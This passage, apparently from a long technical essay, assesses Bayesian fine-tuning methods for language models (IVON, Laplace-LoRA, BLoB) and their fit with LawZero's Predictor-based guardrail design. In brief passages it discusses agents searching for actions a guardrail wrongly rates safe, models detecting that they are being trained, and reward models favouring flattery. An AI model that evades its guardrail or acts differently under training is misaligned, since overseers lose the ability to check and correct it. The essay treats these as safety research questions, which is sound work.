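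Lin and colleagues did measure probabilities on longer text. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Bayesian-LoRA reduced the NLL per token from 1.75 to 1.66. Here the model predicts each next token of an existing article, so the test covers the whole vocabulary but not text the model writes itself. They also fine-tuned two larger Qwen models on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, and scored the probabilities in the step-by-step reasoning as well as the final answers:

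| Method | 14B accuracy (%) | 14B NLL | 30B accuracy (%) | 30B NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 49.8 | 2.17 | 61.8 | 1.10 |
| Temperature scaling | 49.9 | 1.96 | 61.7 | 1.02 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 49.8 | 0.81 | 61.8 | 0.90 |
| BLoB | 47.2 | 1.21 | 60.4 | 0.99 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 51.1 | 0.51 | 61.9 | 0.72 |

These are the largest models in the experiments described here, and Bayesian-LoRA scored best on both. The larger one is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token.

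Temperature scaling did surprisingly poorly. It had nearly matched Laplace-LoRA on LLaMA2-7B, but on the 14B model it achieved only 15% of Laplace-LoRA's improvement in NLL. On WikiText-2 it made the NLL slightly worse. A temperature of 1 leaves every prediction unchanged, so a well-chosen temperature should rarely do harm. Lin and colleagues may not have tuned it carefully for these tasks, in which case their lead over this baseline could be smaller than it looks.

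### Weight noise for exploration in reinforcement learning

In August 2026, *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* used IVON's posterior for a different purpose, exploration in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a model writes several solutions to a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The experiments used models with about 7 billion weights. The posterior apparently covers all of them, since the paper mentions no adapters and says that adding noise takes more resources as the model grows.

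The baseline, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each solution against the others for the same problem by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, each correct one scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, each scores zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A common remedy is to raise the sampling temperature to make the solutions more varied, but this flattens the token probabilities without changing their order, and high temperatures produce a lot of nonsense. Random changes to the weights can change which token is most likely.

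The best of the paper's three methods, C3PO, draws four weight settings from IVON's posterior at each step, generates four solutions with each, and compares all 16 as one group. On the open model Olmo 3, C3PO averaged 44.0% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.0% for GRPO trained with AdamW. On Qwen2.5-Math, the averages were 46.9% and 45.4%. C3PO also raised Olmo's score on a set of recent programming problems from 13.8% to 15.2%. These gains are modest, but when the researchers repeated the Olmo mathematics comparison with three random seeds, C3PO scored higher each time, by 0.9 points on average.

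C3PO needs almost the same amount of computation as GRPO, but each step took about 1.5 times as long because current software is slow at switching between weight settings. It partly made up for this by learning faster. On the programming problems, it reached GRPO's final score after 162 of 270 steps. If steps on those problems were slower by the same factor, it would have reached that score in a little over 90% of GRPO's total time.

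The amount of noise has to be right. When the researchers gave the posterior ten times the variance, Olmo's training with C3PO collapsed and the score fell to zero. Fixed noise of the same overall size for every weight scored 42.1%, below GRPO. They take this as evidence that learning a separate width for each weight matters.

That conclusion is doubtful, because IVON's widths were probably almost uniform too. After an earlier fine-tuning stage on about 2 million examples, more than 92% of the curvature values were still within 10% of their starting point. The main runs started the curvature at a constant and lasted only 559 steps, so with the paper's β2 of 0.9999, the starting value would still have about 95% of the weight in the curvature average at the end. Such small differences in width seem unlikely to explain a gap of almost two points, which may instead come from random variation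 or some other difference between the two set-ups.

Two of the paper's three authors helped develop IVON, and nobody outside the group appears to have repeated the experiment. The paper also reports no calibration scores, although they would be valuable because other forms of post-training often make models overconfident. A model trained this way already has a posterior that researchers could use to test whether variational learning prevents overconfidence.

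## How closely these methods approximate a Bayesian posterior

IVON and Laplace-LoRA both produce a Gaussian over weights, but good scores don't prove that this Gaussian resembles the Bayesian posterior. Variational training could improve scores simply by finding better weights. There is fairly good evidence that it does find them, but much weaker evidence that it finds an accurate posterior, especially for language models. IVON-LoRA's posterior is, by design, far narrower than the one Bayes' rule gives.

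### What an independent Gaussian leaves out

IVON ignores correlations between weights, which can hide uncertainty about unfamiliar cases. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the two inputs were almost always equal in the training data. The data then determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference. Suppose also that each weight has a posterior standard deviation of 1 and that their correlation is −0.99. For a familiar input with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the errors in the weights nearly cancel, so the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.14. For an unfamiliar input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the errors add up, and the standard deviation is 2.0.

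The independent Gaussian that scores best on the variational objective gives each weight a standard deviation of only 0.14, because a large change to either weight alone would make the sum wrong. The prediction has a standard deviation of 0.20 for both inputs, which is slightly too large for the familiar input and ten times too small for the unfamiliar one. Laplace-LoRA should reduce this problem because its Kronecker factors keep some of the correlations between weights.

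Both methods also describe only one solution, while a network's posterior usually has many peaks. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, 2021) studied this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the weights as a particle sliding over the loss surface and records its position after each long slide. With enough time, the recorded positions become samples from the exact posterior. They ran HMC on a small image network using 512 of Google's TPU chips, took three samples from a single run, and plotted the posterior on the plane through them. The samples lay on three seemingly separate peaks. Izmailov and colleagues expect variational and Laplace methods to miss many good solutions, because these methods typically fit a Gaussian to one peak.

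*Liberty or Depth* (2020) argues that deep networks don't need complex posteriors over their weights. This fits the finding by Foong and colleagues that independent Gaussians can express much more in networks with two or more hidden layers. The paper compared independent and correlated Gaussians with HMC samples, but it started every HMC run at a solution that variational learning had already found and considered only one peak. The comparison is a reasonable test of how well a Gaussian describes the posterior near that peak, but it can't show how much the Gaussian misses elsewhere.

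### Gains that don't need averaging

Most of IVON's accuracy gain remains when a model uses only the mean weights, which suggests that the posterior isn't the main source of that gain. On ImageNet, the mean alone kept about four-fifths of IVON's accuracy lead over SGD, and IVON-LoRA was slightly more accurate with the mean than with ten samples from the posterior.

Averaging mattered even less for GPT-2. Shen and colleagues plotted perplexity against the number of samples, and it fell only from about 14.50 to 14.47. They don't state which model the plot shows, and the values match none of their three final scores. Whichever model it was, the drop is only about 0.002 nats per token, less than a fifth of IVON's smallest lead over AdamW. In their experiments on IMDB, a set of film reviews, averaging made the results worse.

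Calibration depends more on the posterior. In experiments by Cong and colleagues on six question sets, IVON-LoRA's mean weights alone gave 63% of its full improvement in ECE over AdamW and 86% of the improvement in NLL, and sampling gave the rest. But on college subjects that the model hadn't trained on, the mean gave 95% of the improvement in ECE and 98% of the improvement in NLL. This is a poor result for the posterior, since averaging should help most on unfamiliar material. The posterior also helped by guiding the pruning.

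By contrast, Laplace-LoRA centres its Gaussian approximation to the posterior on the weights from ordinary fine-tuning, so its entire improvement in calibration comes from the Gaussian. This shows that an approximate posterior can correct overconfidence, but it is weaker evidence that the approximation is accurate, because temperature scaling, which uses no posterior, often does nearly as well.

### Flat minima as a rival explanation

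The random noise that IVON adds during training may improve the mean weights by itself. For a small amount of noise, the average loss around m is roughly

ℓ(m) + ½ Σ σ²h

where the sum runs over all the weights. Noise therefore adds more to the loss where the curvature h is high. Take two solutions for a single weight that fit the training data equally well, one with a curvature of 4 and the other with a curvature of 400. With σ = 0.05, noise adds 0.005 to the loss at the flatter solution and 0.5 at the sharper one. IVON would eventually narrow its Gaussian at the sharper solution, but this increases the KL penalty, so it would still prefer the flatter one.

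Many researchers believe that flat solutions predict better on new data because a small mismatch between the training data and the new data harms them less. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for flat solutions without using a posterior. At each step it moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. SAM lowers roughly the worst nearby loss, while variational learning lowers the average nearby loss. Shen and colleagues discuss this connection.

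*Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* supports the flatness explanation. It finds that variational learning can reach flatter solutions than gradient descent, and that the flatness depends on the posterior's width and the number of random samples per step. The effect of the number of samples comes from noisy optimization rather than from Bayes' rule, because the variational objective is an average over the whole posterior and doesn't depend on how many samples an optimizer uses to estimate it.

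The paper also mentions theories that connect variational learning to good predictions, such as PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the expected error of a randomly perturbed model. Flatness and variational theory are therefore compatible explanations for why the weights are good, and neither requires the Gaussian to be close to the true posterior.

### How narrow IVON-LoRA's posterior is

The clearest departure from Bayes' rule is the choice of effective sample size, λ. On ImageNet, Shen and colleagues set λ to the number of training examples, which is standard. Cong and colleagues set it "empirically" to 500,000 for three of their six question sets and 1,000,000 for the others. ARC-Challenge has about 1,100 training questions, so a λ of 500,000 treats each question as about 450 independent copies. Repeated training can't justify this λ, because the model saw only 40,000 questions even if every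 repeat is counted as a new one.

For the same curvature and weight decay, multiplying λ by 450 makes the posterior's standard deviation about 21 times smaller. The mismatch is larger in Cong's experiments on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. One of them, RTE, tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and has about 2,500 training examples. A λ of 5 million is equivalent to using 2,000 copies of each example, which makes the posterior about 45 times too narrow. Cong and colleagues used only the mean weights for GLUE predictions, so the narrow posterior affected training but not the final predictions directly.

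They made this choice because a larger λ can stabilize training. If we ignore weight decay, a λ of 1,100 would raise the starting σ from 0.02 to 0.43. Noise of that size on every adapter weight would probably swamp what the adapter had learned.

Cong and colleagues also tried changing λ after training. On the unfamiliar college subjects, multiplying λ by five raised average accuracy from 41.8% to 42.9%, while ECE went from 12.0 to 12.1 and NLL from 1.27 to 1.28. The posterior was already so narrow that narrowing it further hardly affected calibration. They didn't report results for reducing λ towards the real number of examples, which would have been a more informative test.

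Khan describes a broader framework of "generalized" posteriors, which allows losses that don't come from a proper Bayesian model, and IVON-LoRA fits within it. But if users choose λ because it works well, the width of the posterior no longer measures how much uncertainty remains after seeing the data.

### The dispute over cold posteriors

Researchers had been narrowing posteriors in this way long before IVON-LoRA. A "cold" posterior is the Bayesian posterior raised to the power 1/T, with a temperature T below 1, and rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. This has the same effect as training on 1/T copies of the data and sharpening the prior. Cooling a posterior differs from temperature scaling, which changes the model's outputs and not the distribution over its weights. IVON-LoRA's temperature is the number of training examples divided by λ, or about 0.002 on ARC-Challenge.

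In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Wenzel, Roth and colleagues argued that the ordinary posterior, at temperature T = 1, predicts worse than a single network trained with SGD. They tested an image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a text classifier on IMDB. Lowering the temperature improved both networks' predictions. On CIFAR-10 they improved below T = 0.1 and stayed good down to 0.0001, while on IMDB the best range was roughly 0.01 to 0.2.

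Wenzel and colleagues also found cooling throughout the earlier literature, in one paper because of a programming mistake. Osawa and colleagues had reduced the KL penalty to between a fifth and a tenth of its proper size, so even the 2019 ImageNet result wasn't a test of the standard posterior. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep learning that worked well at T = 1, and asked what use a more accurate approximation would be if the true posterior was poor.

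Izmailov and colleagues used HMC and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. At T = 1, their Bayesian networks were more accurate than networks trained with SGD and deep ensembles, which average several networks trained from different random starting points. They also reran Wenzel's code and traced the cold-posterior effect mainly to data augmentation (adding flipped or cropped copies of training images), since the effect disappeared without it. Augmentation gives a network more information than the original number of images implies, so some cooling is reasonable.

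This is a convincing explanation for the image results, but it doesn't obviously explain the result on IMDB, where the two groups disagree directly. Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 1 gave the best accuracy and NLL on IMDB, although colder posteriors had a slightly lower ECE. Wenzel and colleagues had used a faster sampler that works with minibatches. It agreed with HMC on small synthetic problems, but that agreement may not carry over to a real text classifier, so the HMC result deserves more weight here.

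Laurence Aitchison, who later co-wrote the Laplace-LoRA paper, proposed data curation as another explanation. If a dataset keeps only examples whose labels several people agree on, each label is stronger evidence than one person's opinion, so the posterior should be narrower. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) reports that curation explains only part of the effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports that curation, augmentation and the prior can each produce the effect alone, so there is probably no single cause.

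*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that cooling helps only if the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning that it gives too much probability to weights that fit the data badly. On this view, cooling is a legitimate Bayesian remedy for a poor choice of model or prior.

These arguments can justify some cooling, but nowhere near as much as IVON-LoRA uses. Cong and colleagues describe no data augmentation. Careful labelling might make an exam question worth several ordinary labels, but hardly 450. Underfitting is the most plausible explanation, since independent noise of the prescribed size would probably disrupt the adapter. In that case, the large λ compensates for the crude Gaussian or an unsuitable prior, and the result is not the uncertainty that Bayes' rule would give.

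### Tests against a reference posterior

The strongest evidence that IVON can approximate a posterior comes from a competition at the 2021 NeurIPS machine learning conference. The competition scored entries by how closely they matched a reference posterior that had taken enormous computation to produce, and an earlier version of IVON won. On CIFAR-10, the class it rated most probable matched the reference's on 78.7% of images, compared with 77.8% for the runner-up. Its average total variation distance from the reference, which is the share of probability that would have to move between classes to make the two predictions equal, was 0.198, compared with 0.219 for the runner-up.

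IVON won narrowly on images, and the runner-up was slightly closer to the reference on a medical dataset. IVON's lead was much clearer on numerical prediction problems, where its distance from the reference was 0.094 against 0.166. Shen and colleagues later got similar results with the published version of IVON. The competition result is evidence of posterior quality, because accuracy alone couldn't win. Still, the winning entry's top prediction differed from the reference's on more than a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images.

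The entry was also a mixture of several IVON runs, so it could cover several peaks of the posterior. A mixture of five runs later beat a deep ensemble on CIFAR-10 in accuracy and NLL, though not in ECE. The GPT-2 and adapter experiments used one Gaussian from one run, so the competition result doesn't apply to them. Training five models would take five times the compute.

*Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) points out that deep ensembles don't directly minimize any distance to the true posterior and wouldn't reach it even with unlimited networks. Yet Izmailov and colleagues found that the ensembles' predictions were closer to HMC's than those of standard variational inference with independent Gaussians. Roughly covering several solutions seems to have worked better than the single-Gaussian approach of describing one in detail.

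A more accurate posterior isn't always more useful. When Izmailov and colleagues corrupted the CIFAR-10 test images with noise, blur and similar damage, HMC did worse than deep ensembles, and at high levels of corruption it did worse than a single SGD network. Cooling the posterior made HMC more robust. The posterior depends on the prior, and a simple Gaussian prior over weights evidently doesn't make a network robust to this kind of corruption.

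There seems to be no published test of these methods against a reference posterior for a language model. The nearest is the test on the IMDB classifier, but that is a small recurrent network that sorts reviews into two classes. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (Qchohi and Rossi, 2026) compares IVON with a last-layer Laplace approximation on something closer to a language model, a six-layer transformer that learns modular arithmetic from examples in its prompt. With both methods, the uncertainty due to limited knowledge fell sharply when the model began to solve new problems, which suggests that both detect a real change in the model.

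When Qchohi and Rossi replaced some of the answers in the prompt with random ones, uncertainty about the model rose much more with Laplace than with IVON. They take this as a sign that IVON is more robust to corrupted prompts, but it could equally mean that IVON's posterior is too narrow. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations without a reference posterior.

An HMC reference posterior for a small adapter might be feasible. The HMC run on IMDB needed about 34 million passes through the training data. If the same number were enough for an adapter trained on ARC-Challenge, and each batch of eight questions took the 167 milliseconds that Cong and colleagues measured on Winogrande, the run would take about 24 years on one consumer graphics card, or two and a half weeks on 512 of them. This is only a rough estimate, because HMC could well need more passes for an adapter than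 for the IMDB network. A large laboratory could afford such a run, and it would allow a direct check of how closely IVON-LoRA, BLoB and Laplace-LoRA approximate the posterior on a real language model.

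## What scientist AI needs from Bayesian training

Scientist AI depends on a posterior over explanations of the world, and even an exact posterior over a language model's weights would not supply it. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted that most earlier work on Bayesian deep learning had tried to represent uncertainty over weights, and wrote that their own proposal was "not a distribution over neural networks". IVON and Laplace-LoRA could still help with the guardrail that Bengio's group hopes to build first by fine-tuning an existing model, but these methods don't solve the hardest problems in the long-term design.

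### Theories and answers in the 2025 design

The 2025 design combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over those theories. Bengio and colleagues separate the two because a theory is often much simpler than its consequences. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. They therefore want to use real observations mainly to find good theories, which can then generate synthetic examples for training the inference machine.

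Suppose an AI agent proposes a software patch to stop a server from crashing. The cause could be a memory fault, in which case the patch has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, or a clock fault, in which case the chance is 90%. The prior halves a theory's probability for every extra bit needed to state it. If the clock-fault theory takes three more bits, it starts out one-eighth as probable as the memory-fault theory. If it makes the server's logs four times as probable, the posterior favours the memory fault by only two to one. The risk averaged over both theories is then 2/3 × 1% + 1/3 × 90%, or about 31%.

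There are too many possible theories to list them all and add up their scores, so Bengio and colleagues propose using generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to generate objects with probability proportional to a score. Here a theory's score is its prior multiplied by its fit to the data. Training can use the fact that the memory-fault theory scores twice as high as the clock-fault theory without knowing the total score of all other theories. A network trained only to maximize the score could generate the memory-fault theory every time.

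A GFlowNet can still miss a theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to mapping the world's mountains with only an altimeter, where an unvisited region could always contain another peak. If the world model never generates the clock-fault theory, the inference machine will output a risk of 1%, however well it averages over the other theories. They suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories to evaluate, which would help in established sciences but much less with a new software fault. They acknowledge that researchers have tried these methods only on short theories in narrow domains, with networks much smaller than frontier models.

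### A single network in the 2026 design

LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded, has since developed the design further. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Predictor that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its target is the posterior over the truth of an enormous collection of statements in natural language, mathematics and code, given a fixed dataset. An Explainer generates intermediate statements that bear on the question, such as "the crashes come from a clock fault". The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements too, and the system can average its answers over several sets of them.

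This design doesn't require a posterior over weights. The Predictor is one function that returns one number per question, so LawZero in effect plans to train a point estimate whose outputs approximate a posterior. This is coherent because a single network can output 31% as easily as 1% if its training objective favours averaging across theories.

A distribution over networks does appear in the safety argument, but nobody would average over it to make predictions. Because training is partly random, repeated runs would produce different Predictors, and Bengio and colleagues want to show that very few would be dangerous. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind a guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm too far. Their bound has the form

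probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized networks at any level of training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. These values are illustrative. The paper gives arguments that R and C are both small, but no measurements.

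The safety argument about C depends on "consequence-invariance", the rule that training must never reward a Predictor for the effects its answers would have on the world. A developer can follow this rule by training on a fixed dataset, which is as easy with AdamW as with IVON. The argument therefore gives no particular reason to learn a distribution over weights rather than a single set of weights.

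### Why a narrow weight posterior misses a rival theory

Suppose the memory fault and the clock fault are equally probable. Averaging over the two gives a risk of 45.5%, so a guardrail should block the patch. A network with standard fine-tuning could converge on the memory fault and estimate the risk at 1% (a logit of −4.6). If a Laplace approximation gives this logit a standard deviation of 1, averaging over the logit's distribution raises the estimate only to about 1.6%.

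Reaching 45.5% by widening the Gaussian would take a standard deviation of about 40. With that much uncertainty on every question, 99% confidence in an answer would fall to about 54%, and the model would be useless. Laplace-LoRA's variance differs between questions, so in principle it could be large for the patch alone. But the variance comes from the curvature around the memory-fault solution, which doesn't measure how well a distant solution fits the logs.

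If some weight settings expressed the memory-fault theory and others the clock-fault theory, an exact posterior over weights would cover both. IVON and Laplace-LoRA usually describe only one peak of the posterior, so they could easily miss one of the theories.

Even the exact weight posterior could give a different answer from scientist AI, because the priors differ. A prior over weights gives each theory the total probability of the weight settings that express it. If the settings for the clock fault had three times as much prior probability as those for the memory fault, and both fitted the logs equally well, the averaged risk would be 68%. But nobody knows how much probability a Gaussian prior over 7 billion weights gives to a clock fault. Scientist AI's prior would instead depend on the length of each theory. It may not give shorter theories the right amount of extra probability, but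 people can at least read a theory and argue about its length.

### What the Bayesian results cover

Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, since a more capable agent could find ways around it. IVON's pretraining results are far below frontier scale, and in the experiments with Bayesian adapters, the pretrained model supplied nearly all the capability. Neither set of results shows that anyone could train a capable Predictor from scratch.

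The Predictor's format need not limit its abilities. For each possible next token, one can define a statement that is true if the text continues with that token. A Predictor that accurately estimated the probabilities of these statements could therefore reproduce a language model's predictions. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would work with the same architectures, data and compute as an ordinary language model, but they haven't tested this.

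The Bayesian results are even less relevant to whether a system can distinguish truth from what people write. A language model learns to predict text, and a posterior over its weights describes uncertainty about those predictions. If thousands of web pages repeat a false claim, training on more of those pages makes the model more certain that people will repeat the claim.

As a remedy, LawZero proposes "contextualization", which turns each item of training data into either a verified fact or a report that somebody said something. A page from the Flat Earth Society becomes a record that the society made a claim, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 50%, and a source would make it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. Seeing the source make the claim raises the claim's probability only to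 60%, even though what the source said is certain.

Bengio and colleagues give requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm. They also assume that the best explanations of what people say will usually involve facts about the world, and that the Predictor will understand factual statements on subjects where it has mostly seen reports. They suggest checking this by comparing the Predictor's answers to factual and reported versions of the same claim, and by rephrasing or translating questions. Good results on these tests would be much stronger evidence of progress towards scientist AI than more low ECE scores on Winogrande.

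The paper's standard for overconfidence also differs from ECE because it compares each answer with the posterior probability. With a tolerance of 0.1, the Predictor fails on a question if it answers above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. A model that answers 1% for the patch when the posterior is 45.5% clearly fails, but it could still have an excellent ECE across thousands of questions.

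Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures become rare with enough training, but they assume that training brings the Predictor close to the posterior on nearly all the questions it will face. The result follows almost immediately from that assumption, since an answer close to the posterior can't be wildly overconfident by this standard. The proof doesn't help with the difficult part, which is getting the Predictor that close to the posterior.

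Prediction has to be fast enough for a guardrail to check every action. In the 2025 plan, most of the averaging happens during training, so the inference machine can answer quickly in one pass. The Explainer adds computation when a question needs more thought. If the system estimates the risk with and without an action, using ten sets of five intermediate statements for each estimate, the Predictor would have to make about 100 judgments. Sampling ten weight settings as well would raise this to about 1,000. A weight posterior would have to improve the guardrail considerably to justify the extra computation.

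### Calibrated adapters in an early guardrail

The best argument that Bayesian fine-tuning is relevant is the short-term plan to turn an existing model into a guardrail. The 2026 design rules out starting the final Predictor from a pretrained language model, but Bengio and colleagues write that experiments with a fine-tuned version could provide evidence about the approach. A developer could fine-tune such a version with LoRA and then use Laplace-LoRA or IVON with hardly any change to the rest of the system.

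LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a set of steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, and the system withholds the answer. The guardrail compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of giving none, so it doesn't block harmless answers because of dangers that exist anyway.

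Overconfidence can change whether a guardrail approves the patch. Suppose the risk of harm is 0.5% if nobody installs it. A guardrail that uses only the memory-fault theory puts the risk with the patch at 1%, which roughly doubles the odds of harm. A guardrail that averages over both theories puts it at 45.5%, which multiplies the odds by about 166. If the limit were a tenfold increase in the odds, the overconfident guardrail would approve the patch and the other would block it.

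Laplace-LoRA could help when there is too little training data. Examples of serious harm are scarce, so a developer might train many times on the same small dataset, which is how the models on Winogrande became so overconfident. "Will this action cause harm?" is also a two-option question, the format in which Laplace-LoRA worked well. If a model estimated the risk at 1% and the logit had a standard deviation of 3, averaging over that uncertainty would raise the risk to roughly 10%. The guardrail would then block more actions, both dangerous and harmless.

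Because a network that approximates a posterior will make errors, Bengio and colleagues also propose putting a confidence interval around each probability and making the guardrail more cautious when the interval is wide. If the limit is 5% and the estimate is 3% with an interval from 1% to 9%, the guardrail could reject the action. A posterior over adapter weights is one way to get such an interval.

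This would address a problem that LawZero's safety bound leaves out. Bengio and colleagues apply the bound only to harms that would require large or coordinated errors, and exclude mistakes caused by too little data or compute. Better calibration is meant to reduce those mistakes, so Bayesian adapters could complement the safety argument, though the argument doesn't need them.

A weight posterior would capture only some possible errors. Bengio and colleagues distinguish uncertainty from too little data from "computational uncertainty", which more training could remove. The two overlap when a network learns from synthetic examples, because more compute can produce more examples. A Gaussian around the final weights could reflect a shortage of examples, but it would probably miss errors from a network that is too small or training that stopped at a poor solution. The 2026 paper leaves measuring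 computational uncertainty to future work.

A guardrail also has to judge actions unlike those in its training data. Laplace-LoRA's poor scores on unfamiliar exam subjects suggest that such a guardrail would need substantial other safeguards. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes surrounding the Predictor with independent verification and operational controls, which seems sensible no matter how well calibrated the Predictor becomes.

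### Bayesian reward models

Reward models offer a partial test of this use. A reward model scores a language model's responses, usually after training on people's choices between pairs of responses. Developers can generate many responses and keep the one with the highest score, but this favours responses that the reward model overrates. The more responses they generate, the more likely it is that one scores well because of a flaw in the reward model.

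In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), Yang and colleagues used Laplace-LoRA to estimate the uncertainty of each score and penalised responses with uncertain scores. Suppose one response scores 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and another scores 3.4 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 2.8 and 1.9, so the first response is chosen instead of the second. They found that accounting for uncertainty reduced the harm from selecting on a flawed score.

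This is encouraging for guardrails, because an agent that proposes actions until one passes similarly selects for the guardrail's mistakes. But a reward model only has to rank responses, whereas a guardrail must estimate the probability of harm and compare it with a limit. A capable agent might also deliberately search for actions that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe with high confidence, and a penalty for uncertainty wouldn't catch those.

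Reward models also learn what people prefer, which may differ from what is true. If the people who choose between responses consistently prefer flattery, more data will make a Bayesian reward model more certain that flattery deserves a high score. LawZero wants to avoid training for approval altogether, so the experiment supports one technique that a guardrail could use, but it doesn't test scientist AI's central idea.

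### The case for a different problem

Laplace-LoRA and IVON-LoRA seem less relevant to LawZero's long-term plan, which is to train the Predictor from scratch on a very large dataset. They mostly correct overconfidence that comes from fine-tuning repeatedly on small datasets, and pretrained models are already fairly well calibrated about text. The designers worry more that a model will imitate human goals or deception, and a model with Bayesian adapters would inherit any such tendencies from its pretrained weights.

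Better results with IVON don't make it easier to search for theories or to separate facts from reports, even though IVON and GFlowNets are both variational methods. IVON might still be useful for training the Predictor if it proves to be a better optimizer than AdamW, but that benefit would have little to do with the posterior.

### LawZero's funding and progress

LawZero began in 2025 with $30 million and a team of more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. It planned to start from open-source models. Bengio said at the time that LawZero aimed to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at frontier scale.

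In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced much more funding, up to C$300 million jointly from Canada and Germany. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives Canada's share as C$150 million and Germany's as €100 million. LawZero plans to use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and build dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada.

The published technical work is still mostly theoretical. One experiment on LawZero's research page tested existing models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activations while it read a sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. With examples in the prompt, they could also learn to distinguish random noise from dropout, a technique used mainly during training. The researchers discuss whether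 a model could use such signals to tell that it is being trained. This would matter for IVON too, since it adds noise to the weights during training, but the experiment didn't test weight noise.

The 2026 paper describes what a Predictor should do but reports no scores from a trained one. A useful next step would be to train a small Predictor from scratch on contextualized data and compare it with a language model of the same size. Researchers could test both on questions where a popular claim is false, and check whether the Predictor assigns that claim a lower probability than the language model does without losing accuracy on other questions.

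## Whether the gap can close before agents become dangerous

Bengio and colleagues want a guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. A guardrail built by Bayesian pretraining would therefore have to match the scale of frontier models, the most capable of their time, which keep growing. The largest variational pretraining run found so far used less than a millionth of the computation of a recent frontier model. Laboratories could close that gap quickly if they chose to, but IVON's results give them little reason to try. OpenAI has already placed one of its models at its top danger level for hacking.

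### A factor of two million

A common rule estimates the computation for training a language model as 6 × weights × tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per weight, and calculating the gradient takes about four more. For the 773-million-weight GPT-2 model that Shen and colleagues trained on 49.2 billion tokens, the rule gives about 2.3 × 10²⁰ operations.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and training xAI's Grok 4 about 5 × 10²⁶. GPT-4 took about 88,000 times as much computation as the variational run, and Grok 4 about 2.2 million times as much. The eight chips that trained the GPT-2 model in up to three days would take about 18,000 years to do as much computation as Grok 4's training. Epoch also estimates that the computation used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a factor of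 2.2 million is about nine years of growth.

That figure measures how far behind Bayesian pretraining is, not when it will catch up. If the largest Bayesian run grew tenfold every year and the frontier fivefold, the gap would halve each year and take 21 years to close. If the Bayesian run grew a hundredfold every year instead, closing the gap would still take about five years. Steady academic progress is therefore unlikely to be enough, and somebody with a very large budget would have to adopt the method.

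### Pretraining and fine-tuning since 2019

| Date | Source | Posterior trained from random weights | Posterior added to a pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Osawa and colleagues | ImageNet classifier | |
| 2023 | Yang and colleagues | | Adapters on a model with 7 billion weights |
| 2024 | Shen and colleagues | GPT-2 with 773 million weights | |
| December 2025 | Daheim and colleagues | GPT-2 with 125 million weights | |
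| January 2026 | Lin and colleagues | | Adapters on models with 14 and 30 billion weights |
| August 2026 | *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* | | Apparently all the weights of two models with about 7 billion each |

Published pretraining runs have become smaller since 2024. The December 2025 run took about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, a sixth as many as the earlier one. Daheim and colleagues needed only a small model to test posterior correction, so their choice doesn't mean that IVON fails on larger ones. But other variational work on language models is also small in scale. *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026), which puts the randomness in the network's units instead of its weights, tests only compact models.

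The fine-tuning record looks much better because it builds on models that others pretrained with standard methods. Samplawski and colleagues explain that a posterior over a small adapter is far more tractable than one over all the pretrained weights. A researcher can go from 7 billion weights to 30 billion mostly by downloading a bigger model. That increase also overstates the progress, because the 30-billion-weight model uses fewer weights per token than the 7-billion-weight model from 2023.

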